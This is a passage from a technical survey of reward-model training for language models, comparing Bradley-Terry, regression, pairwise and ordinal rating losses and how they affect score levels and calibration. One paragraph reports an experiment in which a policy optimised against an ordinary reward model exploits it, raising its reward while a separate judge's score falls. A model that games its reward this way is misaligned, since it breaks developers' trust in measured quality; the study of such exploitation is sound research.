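| A, worse | 0.02 | 0.155 | 0.05 |
| B, better | 0.98 | 0.845 | 0.95 |
| B, worse | 0.90 | 0.155 | 0.71 |

With comparisons across prompts, the classifier ranks all four completions correctly. But the win probabilities average 0.5 whatever the quality of the pool. If the data contained only bad completions, the better half would still win most of their comparisons. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons across prompts also improved selection within a prompt, especially when a prompt's completions were similar in quality.

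### Centring the score before the sigmoid

A pointwise loss can avoid the contradictory labels for good and bad pairs by measuring each score relative to the other completion. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for partial completions, using a reward model that scores a completion after every token. For a partial version of the chosen completion with score r, the loss is −log σ(r − m), where m is the mean score of all partial versions of the rejected completion. Partial versions of the rejected completion get the label 0, and the mean score for the chosen completion is subtracted from their scores. Zhou and colleagues subtract these means because the sigmoids of the original scores were often close to 0 or 1, which made them hard to distinguish.

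The aim is for neighbouring partial completions to have similar scores when the added token was predictable. The loss for each partial completion is therefore weighted by the product of the next token's probability and the reward model's confidence in the correct label for the neighbouring partial completion. In the total loss, this part has a weight of 0.1 and the Bradley-Terry loss on full completions has a weight of 0.9.

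Zhou and colleagues added the loss to GRM, an existing method for training reward models. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0 to 75.8. With Llama-3-8B, it raised accuracy less, from 86.3 to 86.8. In an ablation on the Gemma model, removing the weights based on neighbouring scores reduced the average to 73.5, and removing the token probabilities reduced it to 75.2, so most of the improvement depends on the neighbour weights. Every version in the ablation kept the centring, so its contribution wasn't measured.

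Centring removes the contradictory labels because a chosen completion then only has to score higher than the rejected one, whether or not its score is above zero. If each completion had only one score and all weights were 1, the gradients would be exactly those of the Bradley-Terry loss. Training holds m fixed when it computes each gradient, so it would push the chosen score up by 1 − σ(Δ) and the rejected score down by the same amount. The preference probability in the four-completion example would stay at 0.845.

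But centring also leaves the offset unconstrained again, because adding C(x) raises r and m equally. With many partial completions, the upward and downward pushes need not balance. If the chosen completion has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, with similar weights and score gaps, the total upward push is about three times as strong. Training can then raise the general level of the scores, and the loss does not correct the rise. The centred sigmoid therefore compares a partial completion with the average of its rival, so it cannot serve as an acceptance probability.

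## HelpSteer2-Preference, with ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Annotators who rate each response from 0 to 4 can give two bad responses to one prompt a 0 and a 1, and two good responses to another prompt a 3 and a 4. Comparing the responses within each prompt would give the same label in both cases. Ratings therefore supply the absolute level that comparisons lack. Unlike the Eurus loss, they don't require each response to be either correct or incorrect.

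Developers usually train reward models on ratings by regression, which minimises the squared error (r − h)² between the score r and the rating h. If annotators disagree, the expected loss is lowest when r equals the mean rating. Adding an offset C to that score raises the expected loss by C², so training determines the absolute level of the scores.

A mean rating is still not an acceptance probability. Suppose a developer counts ratings of 3 or more as acceptance. If every annotator rates a response 3, its mean is 3 and its acceptance probability is 1. If half rate it 4 and half rate it 2, the mean is the same but the acceptance probability is 0.5. Differences between mean ratings aren't logits of preference probabilities either. Annotators might prefer a response rated 3 to a response rated 2 in 90% of comparisons, but the sigmoid of the score difference, σ(1), is only 0.73. To get either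 probability, a developer has to fit another curve that maps scores to probabilities.

### Collecting both labels

Few data sets contained both ratings and purpose-made comparisons, so nobody could tell whether regression or the Bradley-Terry loss made better use of human judgment. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released both for the same responses. The prompts and ratings come from HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Three to five annotators per prompt rated both responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie.

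Annotators could also answer that neither response was valid. This "both bad" label would give a comparison some information about the responses' absolute quality, but Wang and colleagues excluded these answers from the training data.

Annotators often disagreed about the comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The raw comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar grades for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those grades were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero raised it further, to 0.878. These steps left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. The helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.791.

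Much of the rise in kappa comes from the selection itself. Suppose five annotators give a pair the grades −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where positive numbers favour the second response. The three most similar grades are 1, 2 and 2, so the data set records the second response as "better", although two of the five annotators preferred the first. The filtering improved ranking. Keeping widely spread grades lowered the best training method's RewardBench accuracy by 1.0 point, and using all the grades for each pair lowered it by another 0.4. But the filtering also removed disagreement that a calibrated preference probability should reproduce.

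The ratings and comparisons mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference grade and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences.

### Regression and three pairwise losses

Wang and colleagues trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One regression model predicted all five attributes and another only helpfulness. For the comparisons they tested three losses, where Δ is the chosen score minus the rejected score and m is 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better or much better:

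- Regular Bradley-Terry: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin Bradley-Terry: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled Bradley-Terry: −m · log σ(Δ)

The margin loss comes from Llama 2. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the training data.

Suppose annotators marked the chosen response as much better, so m is 3. If the model scores it 1 point higher than the rejected one, the gradient widening that difference has size 0.27 for the regular loss, 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss. If the model scores it 3 points lower, the sizes are 0.95, 1.00 and 2.86. The scaled loss therefore gives its largest gradients to serious mistakes, while the margin loss gives a correctly ordered pair almost as large a gradient as a badly misordered one. Both variants can distort preference probabilities, as the earlier examples of margins and weights showed.

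| Training | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then regular | 92.7 | 82.9 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 93.0 | 83.8 | 95.8 |
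| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of label matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of the preference.

We can't draw finer distinctions from the table. With 2,985 test pairs and an accuracy of 93%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues also evaluated several checkpoints of each model on RewardBench and reported the best, which favours methods with more variable results. The two kinds of training weren't matched exactly either, because filtering removed about a third of the comparison pairs.

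### Ratings first, comparisons second

The best results came from using the two kinds of label in sequence:

1. Train the network on helpfulness ratings for two passes through the data.
2. Continue from those weights with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss for one pass through the comparisons. A second pass led to overfitting.
3. Extrapolate the weights beyond the second model, along the line from the regression model to that model. Wang and colleagues found the distance by trying different factors and settled on 1.52.

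The second step raised the average from 93.0 to 93.7, and the third raised it to 94.1. The purpose-made comparisons seem to matter, because when Wang and colleagues derived comparisons from the ratings instead, the second step gave 92.9, no better than regression alone. Removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench lowered the second step's average from 93.7 to 93.3.

The model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, placing first among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024, ahead of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 93.8. RewardBench 2, which Thies and colleagues used for their calibration measurements, has since replaced that benchmark. Scores on the two aren't comparable, because random guessing gets 25% on RewardBench 2's sets of four candidates and 50% on RewardBench's pairs.

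Training on comparisons after ratings has a serious drawback for calibration, because the final scores lose the meaning the ratings gave them. The regression model's scores usually lie between 0 and 4, where 0 is not helpful and 4 is perfectly helpful. After the comparison stage and the extrapolation, scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A response with a score of −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected, yet σ(−15) is 0.0000003. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so updates to the shared weights can shift it, and extrapolation can shift it further. The ratings still improved the final model's ranking.

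Training with Bradley-Terry first and regression second would tie the scores to the rating scale again, but this order worked less well. The resulting model scored 92.2, below the 93.0 for regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to very large initial losses. For example, a score of −15 for a response rated 3 has a squared error of 324. Rescaling and shifting the last layer before the regression stage might avoid this, but they did not test it.

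The drift did no visible harm in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used the 94.1 model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with REINFORCE. In their setup, the algorithm sampled four responses per prompt and subtracted from each response's reward the mean reward of the other three. This removes the prompt's offset, as GRPO does. The language model's score on Arena Hard, a test of responses to difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. The score reached only 58.6 with PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that errors in this estimate caused the lower score. The estimate has to track each prompt's offset as well as the quality of the responses.

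HelpSteer2-Preference recommends regression models for filtering training data by an absolute threshold, and Bradley-Terry models only for choosing among responses to the same prompt. This fits the earlier finding by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski that regression models trained on HelpSteer2 had their clearest advantage when selecting responses across prompts.

Wang and colleagues call the regression scores "well-calibrated", but their evidence is that the scores usually stay within the range of the ratings. A model that gave every response a 2 would also meet that standard. They did not compare predicted with observed ratings or calculate an ECE. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises treating scores from models that judge one response at a time mainly as relative signals unless someone has explicitly validated their calibration.

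### Two heads on one network

Training on both labels at once can preserve the anchor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach two linear output layers, or heads, to one language model. The comparison head returns a single score, w·f(x, y), where f is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. The ratings head returns one predicted rating per attribute, V·f(x, y). The training loss is

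L = E[−log σ(w·f(x, y_c) − w·f(x, y_r))] + E[‖V·f(x, y) − h‖²],

where h is now the list of ratings for one response. The two averages can run over different data sets, so a developer can add a small set of ratings to a large set of comparisons. Both heads shape f, and one pass through the network gives both outputs.

The squared error anchors the level of the ratings head but leaves the comparison head's offset free. Zhang and colleagues test each head alone and the average of the two, but the average includes the free offset. They also use the plain mean of the predicted attributes as a score, which is hard to read as quality when the attributes include complexity and verbosity. A response rated 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, and 1 each for complexity and verbosity has a mean of 2.4. A wordier response rated 2, 2, 4, 3 and 3 on the same attributes has a mean of 2.8,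 although it is less helpful and less correct. The helpfulness output alone is the better choice for a developer who needs an absolute level.

**From squared error to preference probability.** Zhang and colleagues connect the two losses with a bound. Let g(y) be the true utility of a response, on the scale where σ(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) is the true preference probability, and let e(y) = r(y) − g(y) be the error of the predicted score. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than ¼, so the error in the preference probability is at most

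¼ · |e(y₁) − e(y₂)|.

The average error in the preference probability is at most ¼ · √(2 · MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the individual scores. An MSE of 0.25 therefore limits the average error to 0.18.

The last step holds only if the errors on the two responses are not negatively correlated, an assumption missing from the proof. Suppose two responses are equally good, and the model scores one 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low. The MSE is 0.25, but the predicted preference probability is σ(1) = 0.73 instead of 0.50, an error of 0.23. Without the assumption, the upper bound on the error in the predicted probability is ½ · √MSE, or 0.25 here.

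The bound holds in only one direction, since adding 5 points to two correct scores leaves the preference probability exactly right but gives an MSE of 25.

The bound also requires errors to be measured on the utility scale. The ratings head predicts ratings from 0 to 4, and the differences between them aren't logits. For this head, Zhang and colleagues bound only the error in rating differences, not in probabilities.

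They also offer a proof that, with enough data, joint training gives both heads a lower mean squared error than separate training. The proof assumes that ratings and preferences are positively correlated and that the network can represent the truth. It also treats the comparison head as if it learned from a noisy numerical label for every response. Real comparisons don't include such labels, so the proof doesn't establish the level of the comparison head's scores.

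A Mistral-7B model trained jointly on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings scored 77.8 on RewardBench with its comparison head, compared with 68.5 for a model trained on the comparisons alone. The mean of its ratings head scored 79.9, compared with 66.0 for a model trained on the ratings alone. The joint model had more data than either baseline, which may account for part of the gain.

A test by Zhang and colleagues is more informative because it used no extra data. They derived comparisons from the HelpSteer2 ratings and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both. The ratings head improved from 51.3 to 56.8, though guessing would score 50. Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from derived comparisons, but their regression model already scored 93.0, so such comparisons may help only weak models.

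Joint training also made the reward model harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues optimised a small language model against each reward model and scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, as a stand-in for human judgment. In the test with Gemma-2B and training data similar to the test prompts, optimising against an ordinary Bradley-Terry model kept raising that model's reward, but the stand-in's score eventually fell. With the jointly trained model, both scores rose throughout. These experiments measured ranking and resistance to exploitation but did not test calibration.

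*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a language model that judges a pair of responses by generating an absolute helpfulness score for each and a forced ranking of the two. Its training reward gives 4 points for the correct ranking and subtracts 0.5 if the ranking contradicts the scores. A further penalty grows with the distance between the values the model outputs and their labels. If the labeled helpfulness scores are 2 and 3 but the model outputs 3 and 4, the ranking is still correct, but the penalty on the scores is 0.6.

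In 78% of the groups of sampled verdicts, every verdict chose the same side. The ranking reward is then the same for the whole group, but the distance penalty can still differ between verdicts. The developers call this penalty "calibration" and observe that it keeps improving during training after accuracy stops improving. It measures how close the scores are to the labels, so it reflects the level of the scores, but it doesn't test whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

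### When differences beat ratings

Developers sometimes turn numerical ratings into pairs before training, which seems to waste information. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove that it can nevertheless help. They compare ordinary regression on ratings with difference regression, which minimises

((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (h₁ − h₂))²

over pairs of responses to the same prompt. This is a pairwise loss but not the Bradley-Terry loss, which they leave to future work.

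Their key condition is that the true reward equals f(x, y) + b(x), where the reward model can represent f and b(x) can be any function of the prompt. To see why this favours differences, suppose a model can use only the length of a response, in hundreds of words. The shorter response is better for both prompts, A and B, but B's responses are longer and better overall.

| Response | Length | Rating | Score from ratings | Score from differences |
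|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | −1 |
| A, long | 2 | 0 | 1.03 | −2 |
| B, short | 5 | 4 | 2.97 | −5 |
| B, long | 6 | 3 | 3.62 | −6 |

Ordinary regression on the ratings learns to score longer responses higher, so it picks the worse response to each prompt. Difference regression picks the better response for both prompts, but it ranks both responses to A above both responses to B. The ratings have the opposite order, which ordinary regression reproduces. If the model could represent b(x), ordinary regression would get the rankings right both within and across prompts.

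The first theorem applies when the learner chooses from a finite set of reward functions. Prompts are drawn independently, as are the responses to each prompt, and rewards are bounded. The error is the mean squared error after subtracting each prompt's average from both the predicted and the true rewards. Leaving out constants and a factor that depends on the number of functions and the confidence level, the upper bounds are

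ordinary regression: 2ε + (F² + F·R) / N_x + v / N,

difference regression: F² / N_x + (v + F·R) / N.

Here N_x is the number of prompts, N the total number of responses, v the variance of the label noise, R the largest possible reward and F the largest possible prediction. The term ε is the smallest mean squared error that any function in the set can reach. It doesn't shrink with more data, and differencing removes it. Differencing also divides the F·R term by N instead of N_x, which makes it 64 times smaller with 800 prompts and 64 responses to each.

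A higher upper bound doesn't prove that a method does worse. Lee and colleagues therefore also construct a case in which ordinary regression very probably chooses suboptimal responses, while the probability that difference regression chooses the best ones approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows.

For linear reward models, neither method is always better. Suppose 1% of responses have some trait, and the model predicts a reward of θ without it and 2θ with it. Ordinary regression can use every rated response to estimate θ, while difference regression can use only pairs in which exactly one response has the trait, about 2% of random pairs. If the model is correct, ordinary regression can therefore be more precise. If b(x) is large and the model can't represent it, difference regression is better.

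Simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt showed the same trade-off. Without a prompt effect, ordinary regression chose better responses than difference regression in every simulated problem where responses to the same prompt could differ in the relevant feature. When informative pairs were rare, difference regression became the better method as the prompt effect grew.

Lee and colleagues also trained linear models on the internal representations of 1,000 Llama-3.2-3B responses to each of 1,000 prompts, using numerical labels from three public reward models. The study measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best response. With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, difference regression had lower regret for all three sources of labels. With 512, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so this result doesn't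 show that developers should convert its ratings into differences. The labels were also model scores, whose prompt effects may differ from those in human ratings.

Regret, like the error in the theorem, depends only on the responses within a prompt, so b(x) is a nuisance term in this theory. But b(x) can contain the information that distinguishes prompts with good responses from prompts with bad ones, and estimating an acceptance probability requires that information. The theorem therefore shows when pairwise training chooses better responses, but it gives no reason to expect more accurate score levels or calibrated probabilities.

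### Strict and lenient raters

Some of b(x) in human ratings is a nuisance, because annotators differ in leniency. One annotator may give a 2 to a response that another would give a 3. An annotator's leniency cancels when they compare two responses, but it remains in the label when people rate responses separately.

In HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated both responses to a prompt, so a lenient group adds a shared offset to both ratings. If leniency varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, it gives the average of three annotators a standard error of about 0.4 points. These errors average out across many prompts if annotators are assigned at random. But if strict specialists rate all the code and lenient generalists rate all the poems, a regression model learns to score code lower.

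The HelpSteer2 ratings show little sign of large shared errors. Differences in annotators' leniency would increase the share of variance between prompts, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that this share is almost zero. Annotators might exaggerate the contrast between two responses they rate side by side, which would lower the share and hide some of the effect of leniency. If the same annotators rated a common set of responses, developers could estimate each person's leniency and subtract it before training.

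## A reward model trained on labels of good, normal and bad

Labels of good, normal and bad are less detailed than ratings from 0 to 4, but they still distinguish a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones. Grades of how much better one response is than the other, which Liu and colleagues and Afsharrad and colleagues use, cannot do this. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from good, normal and bad labels. For each response, it outputs a probability for every rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. Its developers trained versions from Qwen2.5 language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each with and without the labels.

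### Reading the ratings from nine digits

The input consists of the prompt, the response and instructions to evaluate the response. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The reward model takes the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 and divides each by their sum:

p(s = i | x, y) = P(next token is i) / Σ_j P(next token is j).

If the digits 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and the other digits have none, the ratings 7, 8 and 9 get probabilities of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. The scale stops at 9 because most language models split 10 into two tokens. For uses that need a single score, the developers take the mean rating, here 8.17. Taking the most probable rating instead caused so many ties that accuracy fell by 8.7% to 17.5%.

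To get a preference probability, the developers treat the ratings of the two responses as independent draws and add up all the combinations in which the first response has the higher rating:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Σ_i p(s₁ = i) · P(s₂ < i).

Without quality labels, the training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ is the rejected one.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this model, in which the difference between the two ratings follows a logistic distribution of fixed width. If the rating distributions can have any shape, the model can fit preferences that single scores cannot. In the earlier example with three groups of annotators, two thirds preferred A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds A to C. The model reproduces these shares exactly if A is rated 9 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise,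 B is always rated 5, and C is rated 8 with probability 1/3 and 2 otherwise.

### The level is still free

The new loss still does not determine the overall level of the ratings. Suppose 84.5% of annotators prefer the first of two responses. The expected loss is lowest if the first response always has a rating of 5 and the second has a 4 with probability 0.845 and a 6 with probability 0.155. With the same probabilities, the loss is equally low if the first always has a 2 and the second a 1 or a 3, or if the first always has an 8 and the second a 7 or a 9. The offset can no longer grow without limit, but it can still move both ratings from one end of the scale to the other.

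The developers argue that training drives the ratings of chosen responses towards 9 and those of rejected responses towards 1. But their gradient formula implies that training can almost stop pushing the ratings apart before they get there. Moving a small probability ε from rating k to k + 1 for the chosen response raises the preference probability by ε times the probability that the rejected response has rating k. Once the rejected response is almost certain to be rated 1 or 2, moving the chosen response from 4 to 8 barely raises the preference probability.

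### How the labels restrict the ratings

The developers reserve ratings 1 to 3 for bad responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 7 to 9 for good ones. The simpler version of their method, Region Tuning, counts a combination of two ratings only if each rating lies in the region for its response's label and the chosen response has the higher rating. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of these combinations.

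This loss is a combined loss, although the developers don't present it as one. Let M(y) be the probability that the model gives to the region of a response's label. Then

L = −log M(y_c) − log M(y_r) − log P(s_c > s_r | both ratings in their regions).

The first two terms are pointwise and make up the log loss of a classifier that predicts good, normal or bad. The last term is pairwise. It is zero if the two labels differ, because every rating in the chosen response's region is then higher than every rating in the other response's region. If the labels are the same, it ranks the responses within their shared region.

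The pointwise terms set how much probability lies in each region, and the pairwise term affects only how that probability is spread within each region, so the terms don't conflict. At the ideal optimum, the probability of a rating from 7 to 9 therefore equals the frequency with which the response would be labeled "good".

Suppose the model scores two pairs of responses, a low pair and a high pair. For both responses in the low pair, it places 95% of the probability in the bad region and 5% in the good region. For the high pair it does the reverse. Within each region, the model divides the probability over the three ratings, from lowest to highest, in the proportions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the better response in each pair, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the worse one.

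| | Low pair | High pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratings | 2.9 and 1.7 | 8.3 and 7.1 |
| Preference probability | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Loss without labels | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Loss if both responses are labelled bad | 0.36 | 6.25 |
| Loss if both responses are labelled good | 6.25 | 0.36 |

Without labels, the loss does not favour either placement. With labels, a pair's loss is 17 times as large in the wrong region as in the right one, and almost all of the increase comes from the pointwise terms. The Eurus loss would have treated the better response in each pair as correct and the other as incorrect, regardless of their quality.

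The preference probability of 0.74 includes only cases where the better response has the higher rating. The worse response has the higher rating with probability 0.09, and the two ratings are equal with probability 0.16. An annotator who must choose would prefer the better response with probability 0.83 if ties split evenly, or 0.89 if they split in the same ratio as the other cases. Measuring the calibration of these preference probabilities would require choosing one of these conventions.

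### Flooding the regions

When the two labels differ, Region Tuning does not favour a 9 over a 7 for a good response. The developers wanted training to keep pushing the two responses' ratings apart, as it does without labels. On a grid with the chosen response's rating on one axis and the rejected response's rating on the other, the permitted combinations form a square of nine cells. The final method, Region Flooding Tuning, expands this square into a triangle. Higher ratings for the chosen response can then be paired with more of the permitted ratings for the rejected one, so shifting probability towards those higher ratings lowers the loss again. Removing this expansion reduced accuracy by 1.0% to 2.9% on a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers.

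Flooding weakens the guarantee about label frequencies because the permitted areas for different labels can overlap. Suppose the permitted areas for "good" and "normal" both included a rating of 6. If a response got each label half the time, the loss would be lowest when the model put all its probability on 6. The model would then give the good region a probability of 0 instead of 0.5.

### Who supplied the labels

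The general training set contained about 130,000 preference pairs, mainly from the public collections Skywork Reward Preference and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o scored each response on qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. The developers averaged these scores and used fixed cut-offs to convert the averages into the three labels. For mathematics and code, they also checked responses against known answers and relabelled incorrect ones "bad". They removed pairs in which the rejected response had the better label. These pairs made up less than 0.1% of the data.

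For a second experiment, on role-play dialogues, six human experts labelled about 31,000 examples. The developers accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed. With three possible labels, at least two of any four experts must agree, so the rule could only have excluded responses judged by fewer than four experts.

The developers describe the method as needing few annotations, but the main experiments used labels for the whole training set. The best evidence for this claim is a role-play run that combined the labelled dialogues with an equal number of unlabelled general pairs. The model can be trained on unlabelled pairs with the original loss, so the two kinds of data are easy to combine. The experiments did not vary the number of labels, so they don't show how few would be enough.

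### The effect on ranking

The developers tested each model on four benchmarks. RewardBench and PPE Preference contain pairs of responses. PPE Correctness has 32 responses to each of its questions, which have checkable answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives accuracy without and with labels.

| Parameters | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
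|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 87.8 / 86.2 | 61.1 / 62.3 | 61.3 / 62.4 | 71.5 / 70.1 | 70.4 / 70.3 |
| 14 billion | 89.3 / 87.3 | 63.0 / 63.4 | 64.3 / 65.6 | 73.8 / 72.8 | 72.6 / 72.3 |
| 32 billion | 91.3 / 88.9 | 63.9 / 64.6 | 66.1 / 67.3 | 75.6 / 74.8 | 74.2 / 73.9 |
| 72 billion | 89.3 / 89.1 | 65.1 / 65.3 | 64.3 / 66.4 | 73.5 / 74.2 | 73.1 / 73.8 |

The labels barely changed the average score, but they raised every model's PPE Correctness score and lowered its RewardBench score. The developers suspect that GPT-4o's labels were noisy for subjective tasks. On tasks where they could check answers, the labels were more reliable and accuracy rose.

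The best earlier model in the comparison, GPT-4o used as a judge, averaged 71.3, and DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model averaged 68.6. These models differ in size and training data, so a test on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is more informative. In that test, replacing the rating distributions with the Bradley-Terry loss reduced accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%, depending on the benchmark.

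The role-play experiment shows more clearly what the labels add. One baseline used the same labels only to weight the Bradley-Terry loss, with a weight of 1 for pairs with equal labels, 3 for neighbouring labels and 10 for a good response against a bad one. A pair of good responses therefore got the same weight as a pair of bad ones, which discards the information about level. With the mixed training data, plain Bradley-Terry had an overall score of 66.3 and the weighted version 67.9. The rating model scored 68.1 without labels and 70.2 with them. On 55.8% of the test questions, the experts had called the labelled model's top-rated response good, compared with 54.1% for the unlabelled model and 51.2% for plain Bradley-Terry.

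The developers also trained ordinary classifiers on the same labels. A classifier that used only the most probable label as its score averaged 54.3 on the four general benchmarks, because it could not separate responses it gave the same label. Scoring by a weighted average of the three labels' probabilities raised the benchmark average to 70.6, still below the 73.9 for Region Flooding Tuning. Region Tuning trains on pairs with different labels exactly as a classifier would, so the remaining gap must come from flooding and from ranking responses with equal labels.

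### Tests of absolute quality

Experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses to test whether the absolute ratings were meaningful. Even when trained without labels, the 32-billion-parameter model generally gave the good responses a mean rating above 5 and the bad ones below 5. The loss doesn't require this, so the absolute ratings probably come from what the language model already associated with high and low ratings, and from responses that tend to win or lose across many prompts. Training with labels moved the good responses to between 7 and 9 and the bad ones to between 1 and 3. The test left out middling responses, where a threshold is most likely to fail.

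Two published examples show how scores from the model trained on labels differ from Bradley-Terry scores. For a geometry problem, the Bradley-Terry model gave the correct answer 0.03 and the wrong one −2.70. For a question about exponents, it gave the correct answer −0.96 and the wrong one −0.39. No single threshold separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. The model trained on labels gave the correct answers 8.06 and 8.03 and the wrong ones 3.13 and 2.05. The developers chose these examples, which therefore illustrate the method's aim better than its reliability.

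The developers also measured calibration on RewardBench. They combined the nine ratings into the three levels and compared the model's confidence with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before reward training | 69.6% | 0.267 |
| Rating model without labels | 81.0% | 0.106 |
| Rating model with labels | 90.9% | 0.052 |

These accuracies differ from the 91.3% and 88.9% that the same two reward models achieved at choosing between responses on RewardBench. They may instead measure how often a model predicted the correct level, which would also explain why the labels raised these accuracies but lowered those on RewardBench.

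The halved ECE is the most direct evidence for the labels, but the comparison favours them because the model without labels could not learn where the boundaries between bad, normal and good lie. A fairer baseline would use some of the same labels to fit a small calibrator to that model's ratings, as Platt scaling does for scores. Other researchers could run this test, since all eight models can be downloaded from ritzzai's *OPRM* collection on Hugging Face. Measuring the ordinary classifiers' ECE would also show whether flooding helps or harms calibration.

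### From rating regions to frequencies

The ratings are partly arbitrary, and a rating of 8 doesn't mean that 80% of people would accept a response. In one variant, the developers used ratings from 0 to 9 and let 6 to 9 stand for "good". Its average benchmark accuracy was 73.8, compared with 73.9 for the main model, even though a rating of 6 meant "good" in the variant and "normal" in the main model.

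The probability of the good region is a better candidate for an acceptance probability than the mean rating, which has the same weakness here as with the HelpSteer2 ratings. But even if calibrated, it would be the probability that the label source would call a response "good". In the general data, that label is mostly based on an average of GPT-4o's scores. A fluent, helpful response with one serious factual error could average out to "normal", although a user who needs reliable facts would reject it. GPT-4o also helped verify the labels in the calibration test, so the low ECE partly reflects agreement with the source of the training labels. A developer with a stricter standard would need at least enough labels that follow it to fit a new curve from the model's probabilities to acceptance.

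The rating distributions are also unreliable as forecasts of how individual annotators would rate a response. Suppose the lenient half of annotators would rate two responses 8 and 7, and the strict half would rate them 3 and 2. Everyone prefers the first response. But if the model learned both rating distributions exactly, its preference probability would be only 0.75, because independent draws sometimes pair a strict rating of the first response with a lenient rating of the second. Training on the comparisons would raise this probability towards 1 by pulling the distributions away from the ratings people would give.

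## Constraints on the mean score, per pair and per batch

A score-mean constraint holds the average score of a pair, a batch or a set of reference responses at a chosen value, usually zero. Like labels of good, normal and bad, this fixes the level of a reward model's scores, though without requiring new labels. It can also stop scores from drifting during training and make the scores of several reward models comparable. But the constraint uses no judgments of single responses, so it cannot determine which prompts have good responses and which have bad ones.

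### A penalty on the sum of each pair

Eisenstein and colleagues needed the scores of the reward models in each ensemble to be at a common level. At each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences. For summarisation and dialogue, the standard deviation of the 25 reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs was at most 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses in a set of 16 more than half the time.

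Five scores were combined by taking either the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum was also tried but worked less well. Free offsets distort the median, the minimum and the standard deviation, which then measures the spread of the offsets along with real disagreement.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + η(r_c + r_r)²,

where r_c and r_r are the chosen and rejected scores and η is a small positive weight. The formula in their paper adds the penalty to an objective that training maximises, which would reward large sums instead of discouraging them. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, gives the penalty as part of a loss to minimise, with the sign that fits its purpose.

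The penalty can reach zero without raising the Bradley-Terry term. For any reward model and any pair, adding the offset C(x) = −(r_c + r_r)/2 to both scores makes their sum zero and leaves their difference unchanged. So if each prompt has one pair and the network is flexible enough, minimizing the combined loss gives the same score differences as minimizing the Bradley-Terry term alone.

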